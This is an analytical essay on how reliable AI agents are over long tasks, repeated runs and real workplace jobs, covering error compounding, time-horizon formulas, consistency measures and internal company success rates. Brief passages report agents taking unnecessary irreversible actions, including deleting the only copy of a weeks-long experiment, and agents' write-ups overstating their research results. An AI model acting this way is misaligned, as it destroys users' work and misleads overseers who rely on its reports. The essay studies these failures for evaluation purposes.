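In October, before METR published its longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian warned that there is no reason to expect the difficulty of such tasks to follow the same nearly straight line as length increases. Difficulty could level off again beyond a day, in which case agents could go from completing week-long tasks to month-long ones with little real improvement. It could also rise more steeply, and then the trend could slow while agents improve as fast as ever. METR could find out by estimating the difficulty of its new tasks separately from their length, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the old ones.

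## How reliable agents are when they repeat a task or work for longer

An agent whose 50% time horizon is a working week fails at about half of the tasks of that length, which few employers would accept. They would want to know how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and whether an agent that completes a task once will complete it again.

The best-known reason for pessimism is Marcus's argument that errors compound. If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

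Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the same formula more hopefully. The number of steps that an agent has an even chance of completing is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, lets the agent work ten times as long. Task lengths could therefore keep doubling even while the gains per step shrink.

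Both readings assume that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before it, and that one mistake ruins the task. But agents can correct their work. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an uncorrected error, so it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%, the same improvement as if it had made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

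### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task so simple that only its length could make it hard. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without reasoning first.

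To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When those answers contained no errors, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models got turn 100 wrong more often as the researchers inserted more wrong totals, even though the answer was graded only on whether the model had added the new number correctly. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Language models learn to continue a text with whatever is most likely to come next, and after a series of wrong answers, that may be another wrong answer.

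Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well, because some ran out of room in the conversation and others made arithmetic errors while checking.

The researchers also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. So this failure looks like a defect of models that answer without reasoning first, and developers had largely fixed it by late 2025.

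Newer evidence from realistic tasks is less comforting. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open models. The runs covered bug fixing, terminal work and biological data analysis. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in every run, and the researchers had a label for every step of the bug-fixing and terminal runs.

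| | Bug fixing | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

After a wrong step, the next one was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. These errors occurred naturally, so the figures can't show that one mistake caused the next. Errors can cluster because a task is hard throughout. But a single false belief, such as assuming that a program is installed when it is not, can also cause a dozen failed commands. Even a model that no longer copies its own mistakes can keep acting on a false belief.

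### Recovery depends on feedback

The last row of the table matters more than the first two. The bug-fixing runs averaged 28 steps and the terminal runs 33. If each step carried the risk in the first row, an agent would complete an average bug fix without a mistake about 43% of the time, and an average terminal task about 17% of the time. Adding the runs in which it recovers raises these figures to about 84% and 32%.

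This calculation is rough because it treats all tasks of one kind as equally hard, but it shows that how often agents recover from errors explains more of the difference than how often they make them. If the terminal agents erred as rarely as the bug-fixing agents but recovered no more often than they do now, they would succeed about 49% of the time. If they kept their own error rate but recovered as often as the bug-fixing agents, they would succeed about 77% of the time.

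The bug-fixing agents recovered because of outside feedback, not because they were more self-aware. They overlooked their first mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but could not fix it, since they had less feedback to confirm a repair. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake only about one time in seven. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in all four scaffolds they compared.

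*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly concludes that when models check their own reasoning without outside help, their accuracy does not reliably improve and sometimes falls. The survey also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-checking is especially bad at finding. If this is right, self-correction could get harder as models improve, though agents with good tests to run don't depend on it alone.

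A separate checker can help too. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in transcripts, then used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, the source of the terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The best of six large general-purpose models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed runs, so a leading model asked to review an agent's transcript is likely to miss where things went wrong.

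### A half-life for agents

Compounding can also be expressed in time instead of steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord did this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If T is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

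2^(−t/T)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. If T is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success rate p is T × (ln p / ln 0.5), which is 0.32T for 80%, 0.15T for 90%, about 0.014T for 99% and about 0.0014T for 99.9%.

Measured horizons fit the model only roughly. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured 15, which is within the margin of error. For GPT-5 it predicts 44 minutes, and METR's original figure was 25.

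Ord also noticed that people did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so their success rate should have been 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20% in METR's data. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but pointed out that averaging over people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

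In February 2026 he gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had found that the failure rate declined over the course of a task for every model, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result. The revised formula adds an exponent, k:

2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k = 1, this is the old model. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people is about 0.37. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two formulas give similar results near 12 hours but very different results at other lengths.

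| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Declining failure rate, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 3.5 minutes | 23% |

The two lower rows fit METR's results about equally well, yet in this example their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost six. Ord gives an example in which the factor is 20, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Any 99% horizon quoted for a current agent depends largely on which formula was used.

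### Longer tasks in 23,392 runs

METR's tasks are mostly technical. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on a wider mix of 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The tasks were grouped by how long people would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which gave 23,392 runs after duplicates were removed.

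In the plain ReAct scaffold, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and was 52% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than compounding predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. The researchers treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as those, so compounding predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model succeeded on 22%.

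By the same calculation, though, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on tasks of at least 30 minutes. DeepSeek V3 should have fallen from 92.9% to 74.5%, but it scored 84.8%. Mistral 24B should have fallen to about 30%, but it scored 63%. The factor of four is also too low, because a task of at least 30 minutes is at least six times as long as one of five minutes or less. A larger factor would lower the predictions, and these models would exceed them by more. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes the results are mixed, and several of the weaker models fell short of the prediction.

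The researchers attribute the supposed extra decline to errors that persist from step to step. But if the total number of errors stays the same, clustering them in fewer runs raises the share of flawless runs, because ten errors in the same run spoil one run instead of ten.

Their data do clearly show that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for agents across different kinds of work. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the average programming score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, so the agent has few chances to make a mistake.

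Success on short tasks was also a poor predictor of success on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both scored about 75% on the shortest tasks, but 34% and 55% respectively on the longest. Adding a scaffold that let the agent keep notes did not improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and it lowered the scores of six. Keeping notes used up steps and filled the conversation. None of the models was among the strongest of 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how leading agents perform.

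### Two agents with the same average

The failure rate can decline with task length even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Ord noted in his first paper that some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Averaging over both kinds gives a curve that flattens out, even when the rate is constant within each task.

METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent's chance of success differs a great deal from task to task. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If it had a 50% chance of success on every one of those tasks, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one in 64.

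Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Together they can measure the difference Narayanan describes between agents that fail on the same tasks every time and agents that fail at random. In the table below, the consistent agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the random agent has a 50% chance on every task. A third agent, which resembles GPT-5 near its horizon, always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has a 50% chance on each of the rest.

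| Agent | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Random | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Like GPT-5 near its horizon | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 66.5% | 33.5% |

The random agent is more useful to users who can recognise a good result, because they can run it several times and pick one. Users who can't check the results are better off with the consistent agent, once they have learned which tasks to give it.

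The pass^k measure comes from the 2024 customer service benchmark τ-bench. Khanal and colleagues cite the benchmark's best-known result, that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but got all eight attempts right on only 25% of them. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have got all eight right only 2% of the time. Even this old model was therefore much more consistent than the drop from 61% to 25% makes it look, though people often quote the result as proof of how erratic agents are.

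Several studies repeated identical runs with newer models. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs, but solved only 14 in all three. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The model always passed 15, always failed one, and passed some runs and failed others on 16, yet its overall score hardly changed from run to run.

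An agent can get the same average score twice while passing different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. But the outcome changed for 17.3% of the tasks, or about 48. About 24 of these passed in the first run and failed in the second, and the same number did the reverse. A company that looked only at the average would miss the new failures, even though they would affect customers who relied on those tasks.

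The strongest models look more consistent, though each percentage here comes from only 20 samples. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents decided three times from identical data whether investment returns were predictable. Three recent models gave the same answer all three times in 70% to 85% of cases, both when there was nothing to find and when there was a weak real signal. The older Qwen3-32B did so in 45% of cases when there was nothing to find and 15% when there was a weak signal.

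*Business Arena* (2026) ran each model ten times in a simulated marketplace. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most money on average but ended one run with less than it started with. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 kept their starting capital in every run. A business owner who could not afford a loss might reasonably choose one of them over Gemini, though ten runs are too few to rule out a loss in later ones.

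Variation between runs also makes small differences between agents hard to establish. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine complete runs and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. If a company announces a one-point lead from a single run, that is almost no evidence that its agent is better.

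### Whether reliability has kept pace

Rabanser and colleagues tracked reliability over several generations of models from different companies, which none of these other studies did. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their study is the best evidence that reliability has fallen behind accuracy, but how strong that evidence is depends on what they count as reliability.

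Rabanser and colleagues divide it into four dimensions with twelve measures in all:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same
- robustness to tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- predictability, or whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm results

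The overall score averages the first three. Safety stays separate because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Progress differed between these measures. Most models coped well when the researchers made one tool call in five fail, and nearly as well with changed data formats. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, especially on the general assistant tasks, where reading an instruction slightly differently can lead an agent to run a different search. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average results better than older models' did, but on the assistant tasks they got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. This makes it harder for users to check only the doubtful answers.

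Outcome consistency, the measure closest to pass^k, stayed low. The researchers calculate it for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and average over tasks. The score is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. If an agent used to fail a task in all five runs and now solves it in four, it is far more useful, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.36. An agent that solves the same three of ten tasks in every run, and never solves the others, gets a perfect score, as does one that solves the same nine.

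The researchers designed the measure to separate reliability from ability. Agents could still be completing more tasks on every attempt than they did two years ago, because pass^k can rise a great deal while consistency stays flat. People's ability to predict which jobs an agent will do dependably has lagged, and that matters most to a company deciding what to hand over without supervision.

They also answer the objection that agents will become reliable anyway once they are accurate enough. They agree that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Two agents with 80% accuracy can still differ greatly if one fails by misnaming folders and the other by deleting documents.

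### How much reliability a job needs

How reliable an agent needs to be depends mainly on who or what catches its failures. A programmer who reviews each change can work with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. If a good automatic test exists, even an agent with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt is useful, since it has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

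If an agent settles 1,000 refund requests a day with nobody checking, 99% reliability means ten mistakes a day, and 99.9% means one. A shop might accept those mistakes and compensate the customers. Aviation has a far stricter standard for the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Retrying a task can't undo permanent damage. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. None were necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory that held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The grader still scored the task as solved. For work like this, a company needs backups and limits on what the agent may delete, whatever the agent's success rate.

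### A barrier or a lag

In METR's original data, the 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, with doubling times of 213 and 212 days. This is consistent with high reliability following ordinary success after a delay. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at the same rate too. The exponent in Ord's revised formula has also changed little as models improved, which means that the curve of success rate against task length has moved towards longer tasks and kept its shape.

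On that assumption, and at the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR found in November 2026, the 99% horizon would reach any given length 22 months after the 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant. The delay would be 28 months with the logistic curve from the table and 37 months with a declining failure rate. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about another year with a constant failure rate and 20 months with a declining one. This resembles Karpathy's "march of nines", but at a much faster pace than he saw at Tesla.

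The case for a lasting barrier rests on the errors that agents make when they get no signal that they are wrong. Longer training on tasks with automatic tests may do little to reduce these errors, and Rabanser and colleagues found the least progress on their less structured test. But neither their study nor the survey's hypothesis about deeper errors identifies a limit that better models could not pass. In the addition experiment, reasoning models overcame a weakness that larger models had not.

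Two to three years is therefore the better estimate of the lag for technical work with good feedback, but the evidence doesn't yet support a date for work without such feedback. Even the estimate for technical work extrapolates from 80% reliability to 99%. Showing 99% reliability directly would take about 300 successes in a row on tasks of similar length, and METR's whole set has 228 tasks of all lengths.

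## How agents do on real work compared with tests

Most of the success rates so far come from tasks prepared for tests. The instructions are complete, the agent has the files it needs, and a grader can tell fairly quickly whether the result is right. Ordinary work often lacks these conditions. A researcher who asks an agent why a training run is slow may leave out facts that every colleague knows, and may not find out for days whether the answer was correct. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how often agents finish the jobs that their own staff give them.

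### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) examined jobs that members of the company's research organisation had already given to coding agents during their work, rather than tasks written for the report. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts cases into categories, decided whether each job had succeeded. OpenAI then grouped the jobs by the estimated time a person would need.

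The classifier covered only jobs where it found evidence of the true outcome, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. OpenAI's graph of success over time omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success generally rose between January and July in several difficulty groups.

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of jobs that agents completed without human intervention, which OpenAI calculated with an updated method.

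| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The second figure is surprisingly low, since programming is supposed to be what agents do best. Serving code must be fast as well as correct and must work with many other systems, which may explain part of the difference. The monitoring jobs may also have been shorter.

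Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, used the lower figure to claim that agents "fail 75%" of complex inference coding tasks. This overstates the failure rate, because the 75% includes any tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If the same was true in March, when agents finished 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, they finished more than 26% in total.

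A researcher might interrupt an agent because it is stuck or because she has thought of a better experiment, so an intervention doesn't always mean the agent needed help. Tests don't have this problem because nobody interrupts the agent.

OpenAI's staff seem to value the agents highly despite these success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports on a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In October the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. In interviews, however, staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex had helped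 to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

This combination makes sense if little is lost when an attempt fails. A researcher who starts four agents at once and throws away two of the results may still be much better off. The same success rates would be much less useful to someone who couldn't tell which results were bad.

### What the percentages leave out

The September report doesn't state how many jobs the classifier assessed or what share it set aside as uncertain. It also doesn't compare the classifier's results with the judgments of the researchers who had asked for the work. Nobody outside the company has audited the figures from either report.

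OpenAI excluded jobs without a clear outcome. These are probably harder to check, so agents may do worse on them. A classifier built on a language model may also accept work that looks finished but isn't. If newer agents are better at producing such work, part of the rise since March could be due to grading errors.

The most important uncertainty is whether researchers changed which tasks they give to agents. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have done so, which means the figures do not isolate the improvement in the agents themselves. Suppose half of the tasks are monitoring, with a success rate of 79%, and half are serving code, with a success rate of 25%, for an overall rate of 52%. If researchers learn from experience and raise monitoring to 80% of the tasks they delegate, the overall rate rises to 68% even though the agents have not improved.

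What people choose to delegate can also lower the success rate. People who come to trust agents may give them harder work, and people who pay nothing for a failed attempt may try jobs that they expect to fail. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex inside and outside OpenAI. Among individual users, the share who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI sorted its own jobs by estimated time, which removes some of this effect, but two three-hour jobs can still differ greatly in difficulty.

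The improvement from 23% to 46% may therefore overstate or understate the agents' progress. The level is more informative than the trend. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs that the company's own staff thought worth delegating, when working without help.

Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's work on developing AI by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the estimate come from Claude itself. The figure is a share of the work, weighted by the time people would need to do it, so it does not show how often Claude fails at the tasks it is given.

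### Naam's comparison with the test results

OpenAI pointed out in November that its models do worse on the jobs employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, thinks this gap discredits the best-known forecasts of AI progress. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time in tests with the length they can complete 80% of the time inside companies. The company figures come from OpenAI's November report and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

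He estimates the test figures by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR time horizons. He also uses *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that forecasts very rapid progress. In every case the test or forecast figure is far higher than the internal one.

| Figure for comparison, at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
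|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the leading models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last estimate is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 and by 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. By Naam's calculation, then, agents at Google succeed at least four times out of five only on jobs that would take a person less than ten minutes.

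Naam attributes the gap between test results and real work to how people build tests. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over the messy ones common in everyday work, even in computer science. He also argues that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. He does not accuse METR or the forecasters of carelessness, since they had no real-world data when they began.

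OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check of Naam's internal figure for OpenAI, 12 minutes. If tasks in the two groups typically take three and six hours, METR's logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours for October and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure, so his figure is reasonable if the formula still holds well below two hours.

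### How much of the gap is real

Critics have replied that some of the jobs in the companies' records were impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to get an unworkable idea to work. METR removes tasks that turn out to be broken, but ordinary workplaces don't. If one job in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and its record can't yield a useful 80% horizon.

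We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that some share of the jobs in both of OpenAI's groups was impossible and recalculating the October horizons for the rest.

| Share of jobs that nobody could complete | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 28 minutes |
| 20% | 4.4 hours | 46 minutes |
| 30% | 6 hours | 1.4 hours |

Naam's multiple of 33 implies a test horizon of about 6.6 hours for the same models, which is 23 times as long as 17 minutes but about nine times as long as 46 minutes. Impossible jobs could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it unless they are much more common than one in five. Agents completed 79% of the monitoring jobs, so at most 21% of those were impossible.

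The claim of slow growth is less robust. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 17 minutes between March and October if every job was possible, but from 21 to 46 minutes if a fifth were impossible in both months. The 50% horizon rose from 54 minutes to 2.4 hours even if every job was possible, doubling about every five months. That is still fast, though slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest tests. The improvement looks much smaller at the 80% success rate Naam chose, because agents were below 50% in both groups and the 80% figure has to be extrapolated.

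Some of his comparison figures are also more trustworthy than others. METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week at 50% success. With a typical slope, that would correspond to roughly eight hours at 80%, which is near the 6.6 hours implied by the multiple of 33. The multiples of 133 and 177 rest on an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80%. That estimate looks too high, because by the same conversion it would correspond to more than 130 hours at 50%, over three times the METR result. These two multiples also compare the best models of the time with the models in the companies' records, so they are a poor measure of how much worse a given agent does on real work than on tests.

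Naam and his critics both have to assume that an hour means the same thing in METR's data as in OpenAI's, and it may not. METR times skilled people who are new to the code. OpenAI uses an estimate of how long a person would need, which will be much shorter if that person is a researcher who already knows the company's systems. In his criticism of METR's chart, Witkin pointed out that METR's own maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than its hired testers. A correction of that size would reduce the multiple of 33 to between about two and seven.

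Nobody can apply that correction with confidence until OpenAI explains how it estimated the times. For now, Naam is right that a test horizon of a working week doesn't justify handing an agent a week of ordinary work. But his multiples reflect several differences in measurement as well as any real weakness agents have outside tests. They also leave out Anthropic, which has not published comparable data and which some of his critics think may be far ahead.

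### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids some of these problems because it uses real jobs with known results. Its 240 projects came from professional freelancers in fields such as animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and it succeeds if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

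A person has completed every project in the index, so each one is possible. Company staff did not choose the projects for an agent, and no automatic classifier judges the results. A missing video or an ugly logo counts as a failure even if the agent reports success.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so the 2025 figure no longer supports the claim that agents cannot do paid work.

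The scores are still well below what one would expect from METR's tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a typical slope should succeed on about 75% of tasks that take 11.5 hours, but GPT-6 Astra managed 21%. The main reason is probably that many of the projects involve images, video or three-dimensional models, while METR's tasks are mostly code and text. METR had already found that agents have much shorter horizons on work that depends on vision.

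A person couldn't realistically be expected to get a perfect score either. If a second freelancer of equal skill did all 240 projects, evaluators would prefer the original work on some of them. The original work had also satisfied a paying client, so the agent's work is being compared with human work that succeeded.

The index's tasks are still better defined than most jobs. It leaves out projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, and each brief contains what the freelancer needed to know. An employee has to find out what the client wants, remember what a colleague decided last month and notice when the plan has changed. Agents could score 100% on the index and still do all of this badly.

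### Developers with and without AI

Companies can also benefit from agents that rarely finish a job alone, if those agents make people faster. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI made programmers faster. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

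The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so the evidence against the large gain they expected is stronger than the evidence for a large slowdown. The programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that already did well on programming benchmarks.

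The trial is out of date as a measurement of AI tools, because the models it tested are far behind the ones programmers use now. Its finding about people's judgement is more relevant today. The programmers were wrong about the direction of the tools' effect on work they had just done themselves, which is a good reason to be careful with staff surveys, including OpenAI's.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks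 they did not want to do without AI.

AI probably helps most on those tasks. The trial therefore lost its best evidence because the tools had become useful, and this problem will get worse as they improve. METR has since tried other methods, such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts, which its February progress report describes (METR, 2026).

Another way around the problem is to give everybody AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

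This is a large improvement for two models released only about four months apart. The pilot does not show how fast either group would have been without AI. The task is also easy to score, since anyone can time a program, and it needs no knowledge of a particular workplace. The pilot is good evidence that a better model makes people faster on that kind of work, but weak evidence about messier work.

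Researchers can also study agents' real work without running a trial, by examining code that a project has accepted. Epoch AI looked at accepted changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository and asked three leading AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would have needed to reproduce each one. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The changes became part of a product that many people use, which is a stricter standard than passing a test. But the human times are guesses by AI models, and the contributors work for a company unusually good at using agents.

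### Research that only experts can judge

OpenAI's records suggest that agents struggle with research judgement, but they come from one company's staff. Several outside groups have tested it more directly.

Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article describes two of the judgement tasks that METR added to its tests in November 2026. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

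Newer models are better at the first task, designing evaluations. According to METR, models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Evidently a design can meet METR's bar and still be of no use to its staff. Matt Putz, who worked on the November report with Kinniment and colleagues, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish. Experts have to read every answer, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a scale with steps such as "borderline".

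In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could produce a new idea whose value is easy to measure. It asked them to invent a method of training models and compared the results with a recent human method that the agents had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although each spent thousands of dollars on experiments.

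The agents' write-ups overstated these results. This did little harm in the test, because Epoch AI measured the gain itself. At work, a manager may have only the write-up, and checking it could take as long as doing the research. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results aren't evidence of how inventive they are.

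*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Together with Epoch AI's result, this suggests that agents find it harder to decide what to try and to tell whether it worked than to run the experiments.

Both comparisons put the agents at a disadvantage because they use only human research that succeeded. Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and the papers in the other study came from questions that people had answered. Most research ideas fail, including those of good researchers. A fairer test would give a group of people the same question, time and budget as the agents and count how many matched the known result.

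Checking is also slow when the work is excellent. OpenAI released its large collection of mathematical results on 6 October. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI points out that AI companies could face a similar burden if agents begin to propose model improvements faster than staff can test them.

### Separating tasks, graders and agents

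An agent can do worse at work than in a test because the tasks are harder, the grading is stricter, or the agent lacks an ability the test didn't require. The reason matters for forecasting because a missing ability could hold agents back for years, while stricter grading lowers the score without any change in what the agent can do.

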